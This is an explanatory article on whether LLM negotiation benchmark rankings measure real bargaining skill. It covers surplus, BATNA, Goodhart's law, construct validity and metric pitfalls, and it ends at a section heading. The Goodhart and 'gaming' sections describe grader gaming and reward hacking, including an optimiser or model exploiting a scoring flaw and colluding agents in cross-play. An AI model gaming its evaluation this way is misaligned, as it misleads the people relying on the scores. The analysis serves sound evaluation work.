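# How to tell whether a negotiation benchmark's ranking still measures negotiation skill

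## What negotiation benchmarks measure and how a ranking can fail

A negotiation benchmark is a test in which AI agents bargain over a price, a contract or a stock of resources. The agents are now almost always large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Software scores each outcome, averages the scores over many conversations and ranks the models. The top-ranked model is sometimes the best negotiator, as readers assume, but not always. To tell when it isn't, readers need a few bargaining concepts, most of which are older than language models, and some idea of how a conversation becomes a score.

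### Bargaining over one issue and over two

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built a simple price game in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate*. A seller whose object cost 40 to produce haggles with a buyer who would pay up to 60 for it, and neither knows the other's number.

A party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, is what it gets if the talks fail. Here the seller would still have an object worth 40 and the buyer would still have its money, so the seller should refuse any price below 40 and the buyer any price above 60. The zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA, is the set of deals that both parties prefer to failure, which in this game runs from 40 to 60. A party's surplus is whatever a deal gives it beyond its BATNA. At a price of 45, the seller's surplus is 5 and the buyer's is 15. The two surpluses add up to 20 at any price in the zone, so the parties can only compete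 over how to divide that total. Negotiation teachers call this value claiming. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 was very good at it as a buyer. It paid an average of about 41 across the different sellers, which left the seller roughly 1 point of the 20.

The zone can also be empty. If the object had cost 70 to produce, no price would suit both sides, and a skilled negotiator would walk away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in its price game and reports that leading models sometimes accept losing deals and fail to walk away when there is nothing to gain. A benchmark that counted only agreements would give those models credit for the losing deals.

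When a negotiation covers two issues, the parties can do more than split a fixed amount. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL, 2024) explains this with two friends who order a pizza. The numbers in this version are invented. The pizza has eight slices, each worth 10 points to either friend. Ann mildly likes cheese, so a full topping is worth 10 points to her, half a topping 5 and none 0. Ben dislikes it, so no cheese is worth 40 points to him, half a topping 20 and a full topping 0. If they cannot agree, they get no pizza and no points.

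If Ann and Ben each take four slices and half the cheese, Ann gets 45 points and Ben gets 60, for a total of 105. If Ann then trades her half of the cheese for a fifth slice, she has 50, Ben has 70, and the total rises to 120. This trade creates value because each conceded on the issue that mattered less to them, which left both better off. Moving another slice from Ben to Ann gives them 60 each, which is value claiming again, since the total stays at 120. A negotiator can be good at one and poor at the other, and a single score may reflect either.

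### How conversations become a ranking

A benchmark's designers give each agent a private payoff through confidential instructions that contain its own limit or table of points. The agents then exchange messages. Free conversation is hard to score because a price mentioned in passing may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bianchi and colleagues therefore make the agents put offers between fixed tags, and Bergemann and colleagues make them submit offers through separate commands. Designers also cap the number of rounds, at ten in the price game above. An agent that haggles past the cap gets no deal, so the cap determines how much an agent can gain by holding out.

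A negotiation benchmark needs an opponent for the model it tests. In self-play, a model bargains with a copy of itself. This shows whether the copies can reach agreement and find joint gains, but when the issue is a pure conflict, each copy gets half the surplus on average, whatever its skill. In cross-play, different models meet, and each model's score is an average over the agents it faced, called its opponent pool. Roles strongly affect these scores. In the ultimatum game that Bianchi and colleagues ran, one agent starts with 100 dollars and proposes how to share them. The agent with the money nearly always came out ahead, so they had every pair of models play in both orders, with 60 negotiations for each order.

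Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, object to cross-play because the opponent is a black box, so a good result may come from a strong agent or from an erratic counterpart. They test every model against the same simulated counterparts, whose hidden limits and rules of behaviour the evaluator knows. The counterparts come in six families, which differ, for instance, in how strongly they react to the agent's recent behaviour and how much their language reveals their real stance. The drawback is that the ranking now concerns bargaining against simulated opponents that the designers specified.

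Then comes the averaging, which looks like bookkeeping and is not. Davidson and colleagues publish one average over all games, where a failed negotiation pays both sides zero, and another over completed games only. As they point out, a very agreeable model can do well on the all-games average, while a tough one may collect more failures and better deals. For games in which a deal is possible, Zhang and colleagues write the relation down exactly:

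average surplus = agreement rate × average surplus when there is agreement

Suppose one agent closes 90 of 100 possible deals and gets 55% of the surplus in each, while a more stubborn agent closes 10 and gets 90% in each. The stubborn agent ranks higher on surplus per closed deal, but over all 100 games it gets 9% of the available surplus and the other agent gets 49.5%.

Ranking by wins and ranking by payoff can put real models in opposite orders too, even on the same transcripts. When GPT-4 and Claude-2.1 traded resources in the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games in which it moved second, and Claude-2.1 won 72% of those in which it moved second. But Claude-2.1 had the higher average payoff when moving second, 2.45 to GPT-4's 1.38.

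Benchmarks come in several families:

- Price games have a buyer and a seller haggle over one number.
- Division and exchange games, among them the ultimatum game, have two agents split or swap a stock of resources.
- Contract games cover several issues at once, such as a rental agreement or the job offers in *PieArena* by Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), who fit one skill number per model to the results.
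- Multi-party games have six agents with private scores look for a package that enough of them can accept, a format that *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* (2026) traces to the "scoreable games" of negotiation teaching.
- Business simulations bury the haggling inside a longer job: the agents in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) run online shops and struck 13,128 deals with suppliers over 90 episodes.
- Benchmarks that draw on human preferences score more than profit, as Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) do in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, across nine settings that include deception and monopoly.

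The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which belongs to an older family of benchmarks, compares programs that bargain over several issues without using language.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Once a ranking matters to people, they try to climb it, and it can then succumb to Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In a first-person account that a blog reposted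 as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The popular wording about measures and targets comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan covers, and all of them can occur in a negotiation benchmark. The negotiation examples below are illustrations, except where they name a result.

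**Regressional** failure occurs because a measure is the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a favourable error. Suppose a dozen models of similar skill play a few hundred games each. The one that comes first has probably had some luck, perhaps a run of easy opponents or of wide zones of agreement, and will tend to do worse on fresh games. Every imperfect measure has this problem. It is the mildest form of failure because an evaluator who knows the size of the error can discount for it, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out.

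In an **extremal** failure, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the extremes. Among ordinary agents, a high surplus per closed deal is a fair sign of good bargaining. But the policy that maximizes this number is to take one superb deal and abandon all the others. *E-Commerce Bench* reports other metrics alongside surplus per deal for this reason. Its results show a mild version of the problem, in which the agents with the most surplus per deal were also the ones that sometimes held out until the talks collapsed.

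In a **causal** failure, two things are correlated, but forcing one up does not raise the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but choosing answers for their length does not make them more informative. Similarly, strong negotiators might ask more questions, and a benchmark might count questions as a sign of skill. A developer could then raise the count by adding "ask many questions" to an agent's instructions, without necessarily improving its deals.

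In an **adversarial** failure, someone who knows how the measure works exploits it for their own goal. The evaluator wants to find the best negotiator, but a developer who wants first place might work out the rule by which a simulated buyer raises its offers and write an agent that waits for the buyer's last concession. The developer might also enter two agents in a cross-play tournament and have one give in to the other.

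*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety, treats the four forms as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism. If a model leads one benchmark and then does badly on another, the result alone doesn't show why. The model may have been lucky, or it may have learned the habits of one simulated buyer, and the two possibilities call for different experiments. Fresh games of the same kind would expose luck, but they wouldn't reveal that the model had learned the buyer's habits, because the buyer would be the same.

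### Three things people call gaming

When a ranking disappoints, critics often say that someone "gamed" it. The word runs together three situations with different remedies.

Deliberate exploitation means knowingly using a weakness in the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, divides cheating on evaluations into solution contamination, where a model obtains information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to earn points without doing the task as intended. Zhu and colleagues argue that head-to-head negotiation is harder to game than an exam, because both parties determine the outcome and there is no fixed answer key. That seems right for leaked answers, but the format protects much less against grader gaming, because a parser and a scoring formula still process the negotiation, and either can have gaps.

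Optimisation can also find a shortcut that nobody intended. A training process or an automatic search over prompts keeps whatever raises the score, and the developer may sincerely believe that the agent is learning to negotiate. If the reward pays for agreements and never penalises bad ones, the result may be an agent that says yes too readily. An accusation of cheating would be unfair here and would not help either. The developer has to change the reward and then check the agent on a held-out game, one that played no part in building it. (A model that reasons its way to a flaw in the grader sits awkwardly between these two cases. The developer intended nothing, and yet the exploit is hardly an accident.)

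Sometimes a test has poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the quality it is said to measure, even before anyone optimises for it. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 misread its instructions in about 20% of its price games, apparently treating its own cost, 40, as the exact price it should sell for. Its low score as a seller therefore partly measured reading comprehension. Neither a rule against cheating nor a secret set of games with the same wording would have changed that result.

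### A small model of a failing ranking

A little arithmetic shows how a ranking can decay even while every competitor improves. Suppose that a competitor's score is the sum of two independent parts:

score = skill + exploit

Skill is the part of a benchmark score that carries over to other games and other opponents. Exploit is the part that comes from a narrow strategy, one that scores well only in one game, against one set of opponents or under one scoring rule. Points from such a strategy count as exploit whether a person planned it or an optimiser found it by chance.

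How well does the score track skill? Write sd for the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely competitors differ. Because the parts are independent, the variance of the score is sd(skill)² + sd(exploit)², and the covariance of score with skill is just sd(skill)². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation = sd(skill) / √(sd(skill)² + sd(exploit)²)

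In a hypothetical early season, competitors' skill has a spread of 10 points and their exploits a spread of 5, so the correlation between score and skill is 10/√125, or 0.89. A few years later, everyone builds on similarly strong models, so the spread in skill has shrunk to 5. Some teams have studied the benchmark closely and others have not, so the spread in exploits has grown to 10, and the correlation has fallen to 5/√125, or 0.45. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen competitors is the better negotiator about 85% of the time in the early season and about 65% in the late one. A competitor who scores 15 points above average is expected to be 12 points above average in skill in the early season, but only 3 in the late one.

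The formula does not include the average level of skill, so the ranking can become a poor guide to who is best even if every late competitor is a far better negotiator than every early one. The ranking can also get worse without any new exploits. If the spread in exploits stays at 5 while the spread in skill narrows from 10 to 5, the correlation falls to 0.71.

Zhang and colleagues found some convergence of this kind when they tested 13 models. Nearly all the leading models had reached the ceiling on closing deals, though they still differed in the surplus they obtained. The problem extends beyond negotiation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used AI benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top systems' scores had bunched together. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical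 tests to compare results. This arithmetic matters most when the gaps at the top of a table are small and reported without error bars.

The model leaves out luck, among other things. In a single run, luck can affect a score the same way an exploit does. Its effect on the average score shrinks as the number of games grows, but an exploit's effect does not, so running ten times as many negotiations makes a ranking more precise without making it more valid.

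Assuming that negotiation skill and skill at finding exploits are independent is convenient but probably wrong. If better negotiators are also better at finding exploits, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the score's late-season correlation with negotiation skill rises from 0.45 to 0.76. The ranking is then nearly right, but partly because the better negotiators found better exploits. If instead the weaker teams tune hardest because they have the most to gain, and the correlation between the two skills is −0.5, the score's correlation with negotiation skill drops to zero.

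The spread in exploits depends on how much people care about the ranking. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyse agents who differ both in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can inflate it. As the stakes rise, what an observer sees reveals more about the agents' ability to game and less about their natural behaviour. In their related paper *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), each agent shifts its visible result in proportion to its gaming ability times the weight the decision-maker puts on that result. If benchmarks work the same way, doubling the weight buyers put on a ranking would double the spread in exploits, so a ranking could become less accurate because people have started to trust it.

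A single correlation can also hide errors at the top of the ranking, which is the part most people read. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that when the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, selecting for the measure does only mild damage. But when the gap is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and its tails are heavier than the goal's, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores. If one team finds an exploit that wins nearly every game, the benchmark's errors look more like the heavy-tailed case than the normal one.

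The formula also assumes that a model has the same skill level against every opponent, which may not be true of negotiation. Agent A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, in which case their order depends on who else is in the pool. The friend who thinks of trading cheese for slices also has a different talent from the friend who then talks her way to a sixth slice, but the formula combines both talents into one number from the start.

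## State what skill the ranking is supposed to show

Anyone who wants to separate skill from exploits in a score must first define the skill. "Negotiation ability" is too vague because people use it to mean two different things.

On the general-skill view, some negotiators are better than others, and a ranking estimates how skilled each model is. A highly skilled model will tend to do well in price games and contract games, against stubborn opponents and agreeable ones. On the matchup view, performance always depends on the game and the opponent. A ranking then shows which models did well in one set of matches, and another set could produce a different order even if neither ranking contained an error. Someone who holds this view may still find a single ranking convenient, but would want to know which matches it was based on before using it to choose a purchasing agent.

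### What studies of people found

Psychologists have long had the same disagreement about people. For decades they tried to predict bargaining results from traits such as extraversion, mostly without much success. *Embracing Complexity*, a 2023 review by Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer, quotes Barry and Friedman's 1998 verdict that this research had left a legacy of "inconsistency and confusion". But a weak link between traits and results doesn't show that there is no general negotiation skill, since the researchers may have measured the wrong traits.

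A round-robin study avoids this problem. Each person negotiates with several others, and the researchers check whether the same people keep doing well, for whatever reason. They treat each result as a sum:

result = overall average + negotiator effect + counterpart effect + pairing effect + luck

The negotiator effect is how much more than average a person gets across all counterparts. The counterpart effect is how much more than average others get when they negotiate with a given person, so someone who concedes easily has a large one. The pairing effect is the part of the result specific to those two people together. Negotiator effects should account for much of the variation in results if the general-skill view is right, and pairing effects should if the matchup view is right.

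In 2008 Hillary Anger Elfenbein and four colleagues published a study of nearly 150 MBA students, which Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes in *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* The students formed groups of four or five, and each student negotiated with every other member of the group, using a different simulation each time, such as a merger or a car purchase. The researchers scored both the value that people claimed and the value they created. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores. This is good evidence for a general skill, because both the partner and the simulation changed from one negotiation to the next.

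Suppose the full 46% reflects the negotiators' own general level, and everything else varies independently from one negotiation to the next. The result of a single negotiation then has a correlation of √0.46, or 0.68, with the general level. Under a normal distribution, the better of two randomly chosen negotiators gets the higher score in a single negotiation about 74% of the time. An average over twelve negotiations has a correlation of 0.95 with the general level. A long tournament can therefore show very accurately who is better on average, but its ranking may predict the result of any one deal only moderately well.

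In the 2008 design, each pair met only once, so if a student did unusually well against one classmate, the cause could have been the pairing or luck. A rematch wouldn't settle the question, because people remember the first round. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, got around this by using twins as stand-ins for each other. As Washington University in St. Louis reported in *Twin peeks* (2018), they recruited 124 pairs of twins at a twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, and had them haggle over fictional used furniture for cash prizes of 1 to 20 dollars. Each pair was split between two tents, and the twin in the second tent negotiated with the siblings of the first twin's opponents.

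Suppose four siblings bargain in the first tent. Seller Rosa gets 60 dollars from buyer Carl and 40 from buyer Dora, while seller Tess gets 40 from Carl and 60 from Dora. Both sellers and both buyers average 50, so nobody is better than anybody else, and the differences in price must come from pairing or luck. If the same pattern appears in the second tent, luck is unlikely to explain it.

In the real data, pairing effects explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. Individual differences explained more of the variation in how people felt about the negotiation, by more than two to one. Elfenbein told the university that "maybe there is no one best negotiator."

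The two studies may not contradict each other. The MBA students could increase the total value, and someone good at finding trades can do that with almost any partner. The twins were dividing a fixed amount, so their results depended on how far the other side would give way. This explanation is a guess, since the participants and designs also differed. But Barry and Friedman studied both kinds of bargaining and also found that traits mattered differently in each. Cognitive ability, for instance, played no role when the amount was fixed. A skill could therefore be general within one kind of negotiation but not carry over to the other.

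Consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee consistent results either. *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, a later round-robin study by Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, found that people behave much the same way with different partners. But a habitual hard bargainer will do well against someone who yields and may get nothing from another hard bargainer. For this reason, Elfenbein (2021) argues in *Individual differences in negotiation* that theories of performance have to include both parties' traits. Boothby and colleagues add that a tactic that works on a stranger can fail on a friend.

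These questions are easier to study in language models than in people. A model keeps no memory of earlier games unless its harness (the prompts, memory and parsing code around it) supplies it. The same two models can therefore play each other hundreds of times as strangers, which lets an evaluator separate the effect of the pairing from luck. A cross-play benchmark with repeated games could publish, next to its ranking, the shares of variation due to negotiator, counterpart and pairing. A single skill number per model, like the one Zhu and colleagues fit in *PieArena*, is a good summary only if the pairing share is small.

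### Reading the other side and profiting from it

Even general negotiation skill has parts, and an AI agent may have some of them without the others. An agent that bargains over many issues has to work out what the other side cares about and then get something in return for providing it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that can do the first can also do the second.

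They had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, colour and warranty, and they repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Random weights set how much each term counted towards each agent's score, which ran from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 for its ideal contract. In some conditions, one or both agents' prompts included a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

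The agents understood these lists. A language model read their reasoning and extracted their beliefs about the counterpart. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most heavily weighted features and gave the right direction. By the midpoint of the talks, informed agents' accuracy had passed roughly 0.7. They had been given the answer, but uninformed agents also did better than chance.

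The agents that had the knowledge benefited little from it. In the table below, the columns for completed deals and failed negotiations come from Cosentino and colleagues, and each row covers 100 trials. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, with every failed negotiation counted as 0.

| Who has the list | Buyer, completed deals | Seller, completed deals | Failed talks | Buyer, all talks | Seller, all talks |
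|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

When only the seller had the list, the seller's score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, but the data rule out a meaningful gain. The published averages evidently leave out failed talks, because the reported errors are too small for data with so many zeros. Including the failures increases the informed seller's loss and eliminates the buyer's gain. However, the failure rates are noisy. In another batch of 100 trials, apparently with the same set-up as the first row, only 5% of talks failed.

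When the buyer and seller wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior got little for it, since their average price was within 1,000 dollars of the average for sellers who held out. The final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

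Cosentino and colleagues also found that when an agent conceded something in an offer, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. This is weaker evidence than the prices in the final contracts, because a negotiator can concede in one offer and get something back in the other side's next offer.

In a further experiment, the prompt reminded both agents to ask for something in return by making them name a concession and a matching demand before every offer. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to efficiency, meaning a contract that nobody could improve for one side without hurting the other. The lists of priorities had reduced the average distance to an efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053. So the information helped the pair create value but didn't help the agent that had it claim any. A benchmark would therefore show a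 benefit from the information if it scored the pair's total, but not if it scored the informed seller.

These results come from two models released in 2025, each bargaining with itself over one kind of purchase, and newer models may well ask for something in return for their concessions. The results show that a test of reading a counterpart's preferences cannot replace a test of negotiating, but they don't refute the general-skill view. If every model is equally bad at asking for something in return, all the scores are lower but the ranking stays the same. There is evidence against the general-skill view only if some models are better at one part of negotiation and other models at another, and finding that out requires comparing many models.

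### What a general skill should predict

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test for a personality trait, which nobody can observe directly. They check whether a test measures the trait (its construct validity) partly by correlating its scores with those of other tests. The scores should agree with tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other traits (discriminant validity).

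The claim that a negotiation benchmark measures a general skill can be tested. If it is true, models that score well in a price game should also score well in a contract game, and scores in the two games should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of format-following or arithmetic. If the two games have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with a test of putting offers between the right tags, the benchmark may mostly be measuring format-following. The games should also use different formats, because sharing a parser is enough to make their scores tend to agree.

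*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) has data for a rough check of whether skill in one role carries over to the other. It reports 1,737 price negotiations among six models, most of them from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 68% of its games as a seller and 66% as a buyer, but GPT-4-Turbo won 8% as a seller and 48% as a buyer. GPT-4-Turbo's record seems to be strong evidence against a general skill, even one limited to haggling over a price. Yet across all six models, the win rates in the two roles have a correlation of about 0.78, which seems to be some evidence for one. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.97, so the question can't be settled from these data. A benchmark needs dozens of models before correlations like this are very informative.

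Jeon and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on general benchmarks tended to negotiate better. They present this as a reason to take the game seriously, and we would expect capable models to have some advantage. But the correlation makes discriminant validity harder to establish, since two negotiation games may rank models similarly only because strong models do well at most tasks.

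Kearns's 2025 thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which reappeared as a paper in February 2026, addresses this problem for benchmarks in general. Social scientists usually explain test scores with latent factor models, which assume a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. These leave out the language model's size, which predicts performance on so many tasks that the main "ability" they extract is often a stand-in for size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size but ignore measurement error, so the abilities they extract fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns combines the two in a model where size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of model scores, this removed a dominant factor that looked like size and predicted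 scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling laws did.

A simpler calculation conveys the idea. Let r(A,B) be the correlation between negotiation games A and B, and let G be general capability, measured by size or by an average over unrelated benchmarks. The correlation that remains between the games after taking G into account is

(r(A,B) − r(A,G) × r(B,G)) / √((1 − r(A,G)²) × (1 − r(B,G)²))

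If scores on the games correlate at 0.7 with each other and at 0.8 with general capability, the correlation between the games falls to 0.17 after controlling for general capability. If they correlate at only 0.5 with general capability, it falls to 0.6.

Removing general capability from the scores could remove too much, because it may be what makes a model good at negotiating. In that case, a remainder near zero doesn't seem to make the ranking wrong, but it does make it redundant. A company could choose its purchasing agent from any general leaderboard without running the negotiation games.

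Few benchmark designers go this far. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Ulurmak and Kurban cite the same review on the rarity of statistical tests. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 61% said they were measuring a composite of several abilities, which negotiation surely is. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared their results with those of a similar benchmark. Two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate, but the shortcomings are too common for that to matter much.

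Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the parts of a composite ability separately and to keep unrelated abilities out of the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required a specific output format, which can be difficult in itself. Designers can test formatting separately, allow retries after a formatting error and check the parser for bias. In a negotiation benchmark, retries would show whether a low-ranked model bargains badly or just formats its offers incorrectly.

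### A claim that could fail

A testable claim has to name the thing that it ranks, which is a model together with its instructions. In the games that Jeon and colleagues ran, sellers without an assigned personality won 33% of the time, and sellers told to be competitive won 65%. The claim also has to fix the score, the games, the opponents and the smallest lead that matters. A reasonable score is the agent's surplus divided by the most it could have got from any deal that its opponent would still have preferred to no deal. An agent can raise this number by creating value or by claiming it. Here is a version for two hypothetical models, A and B:

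> When A and B have the same instructions and harness, A's average score in two-party text negotiations over one to five issues is at least 3 percentage points higher than B's. Failed talks count as zero, and deals worse than the agent's BATNA count as losses. A keeps this lead on held-out games against a stated pool of opponents that neither developer could practise on. A leads in both single-issue and multi-issue games when the two are scored separately. Where no good deal is possible, A accepts a bad one no more often than B. A still leads when both models have a calculator and may correct formatting errors.

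Each sentence can turn out to be false, with different implications. If A leads in single-issue games and B leads in multi-issue games, the benchmark needs two rankings. If A's lead disappears once both models have calculators, the lead came from arithmetic, although A may still be the better purchase for a company that won't supply a calculator. If the confidence interval for the lead runs from 1 to 6 points, the result is inconclusive and the evaluator needs more games.

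Someone who holds the matchup view can make a narrower claim, such as that A earns more than B when buying office supplies from one supplier's sales agent. This claim is just as testable, and it is more useful to a company that buys from that supplier every week.

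## Test whether the score can rise without better negotiation

Once a claim names a score, someone should try to raise that score without negotiating any better. This is possible with most commonly used scores, usually through a simple habit such as agreeing to everything. An evaluator can find many of these habits with arithmetic before paying for any new negotiations.

### Three agents and three winners

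Three hypothetical agents play the same price games, and each game has 100 points of surplus to divide. Agent A is agreeable and closes 98% of the deals, keeping 30% of the surplus in each. Agent B is stubborn and closes 60%, keeping 65%. Agent C closes 85% and keeps 50%. Existing benchmarks use all five of the scores below.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | **98%** | 60% | 85% |
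| Share of surplus in closed deals | 30% | **65%** | 50% |
| Expected surplus per game | 29.4 | 39 | **42.5** |
| Joint surplus per game | **98** | 60 | 85 |
| Win rate, ignoring ties | 0% | **100%** | no score |

The easiest way for an agent to raise its deal rate is to accept whatever the other side proposes, and less extreme ways of giving in work nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues ran a script that gives up 30% of its remaining room to concede with every offer. It closed 99.9% of the possible deals in their price games, matching the best of 13 language models, but got only 39% of the surplus. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average deal rate of five models, 88.5%, although it was the oldest of them.

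An agent can raise its average share of surplus in closed deals by abandoning all but the best deals. Averages over closed deals can also hide large differences among weak agents. When Zhang and colleagues converted their games into dollars, the agents at the bottom of the table had similar profit margins, about 26%, but the share of the available profit they failed to earn differed by tens of percentage points.

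Win rate counts a win whenever an agent gets more than its opponent, whether by one point or by fifty. Bianchi and colleagues exclude ties, including negotiations that end without a trade. An agent can therefore protect its win rate by refusing any deal that gives it less than half. If agent B gets 65% in every deal it makes, it has a perfect win rate, however many of its negotiations fail. Agent C always splits evenly, so all its games are ties and it has no win rate, even though it earns the most.

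Joint surplus adds up what both sides gain. In a price game, the total is fixed, so joint surplus measures only the deal rate. It is more informative when there are several issues. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gives an example where one agent earns 48 points and the other 52 when 140 were possible, an efficiency of 71.4%. A split of 100 to 0 would have had the same efficiency. An agent can therefore score well by revealing all its priorities and letting the other side take the gains.

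In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had models play both sides of three games and scored the pair. In one game, they measured how far each deal was from being Pareto-efficient. In their example, two players divide a book, two hats and two balls. One mostly wants the balls and the other mostly wants the book, and they agree on a division worth 9 points to the first and 7 to the second. If the first player had given everything away, the division would have been worth 0 and 10. That division is also Pareto-efficient, because the first player could gain only by taking something the second values.

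For another game, they used the harmonic mean of the two players' scores, which penalises lopsided deals. Two scores of 50 have a harmonic mean of 50, while 65 and 35 have one of 45.5. This removes the reward for giving everything away, but it also penalises successful value claiming.

Hakimov and colleagues then multiplied quality by the share of games that the models completed without breaking the rules. GPT-5's score rose from 32.3 to 87.9 points in the English version of the book-and-balls game when reasoning was switched on. Better trades or fewer broken rules could explain the rise, and the combined score doesn't separate the two.

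### Where expected surplus can mislead

Expected surplus depends on both the deal rate and the share kept, so an agent can't raise it just by agreeing more or refusing more. It is the best of the five for a company that wants to earn money from its deals, though it still depends on which games the benchmark includes.

Suppose that in a fifth of the games no price suits both sides. B and C walk away from these games, but A makes a deal in every one and loses 20 points each time. A's average falls from 29.4 to 19.5 (0.8 × 29.4 − 0.2 × 20). B's falls to 31.2 and C's to 34, because a fifth of their games now earn nothing. A's deal rate rises to 98.4%, while B's drops to 48% and C's to 68%.

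The order by expected surplus stays the same here, but it could change if the agents' scores were closer. An agent that closes 95% of possible deals and keeps 46% of the surplus earns 43.7 points per game, slightly more than C. If it also signs deals at a loss of 20 points when no profitable deal is possible, C overtakes it once such games make up about 6% of the total. A benchmark without these games would rank the two in the wrong order for a buyer who faces such situations more often than that.

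A score can also depend on how quickly agents reach a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes 720 supply-chain negotiations by GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. Higher effort brought faster agreements, averaging 2.53 rounds at the highest level and 2.95 at the lowest. When the scoring discounted gains from later deals, efficiency rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. Without that discount, efficiency did not improve significantly. Whether extra reasoning made GPT-5.2 a better negotiator therefore depends on whether delay harms the user. The benchmark's designers have to decide whether it does and state their answer.

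### Scores that depend on opinion

Some evaluators ask another language model to read the transcript and grade the negotiator. An agent could raise its grade without changing the price by using textbook negotiation language, such as asking about interests, explaining each concession, and thanking the other side. To test the judge, an evaluator can keep every offer the same, rewrite the messages in a plainer or more polished style, and have the judge grade them again. If the grades change, they partly measure style. Style may matter to a company that wants to keep its suppliers, but then the evaluator should score it separately. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by computing all their metrics from logged actions, and they publish no combined score.

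Human opinion can enter a score through its weights. Oh and colleagues showed 180 people pairs of negotiation transcripts and asked which was better. They then fitted a buyer's score to the answers:

score = 1.01 × share of surplus + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × product match

Price reduction is the fraction of the gap between the seller's opening price and its cost that the buyer negotiated away. Product match is the similarity between what the buyer wanted and what it bought. The score predicted people's choices better than profit did, with an AUC (roughly the chance of ranking a preferred transcript above a rejected one) of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit.

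But a buyer that pays exactly its own limit for the product it wanted gains no surplus and still gets the full 1.10 for the match. It also gets a little more for the price reduction, since these games always start with a price above the buyer's limit. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged only 1.04 across the nine settings. People may well be right to value getting the correct product, but as a measure of bargaining, the score gives a lot of credit for something a buyer can get by paying its maximum.

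### When the score counts items

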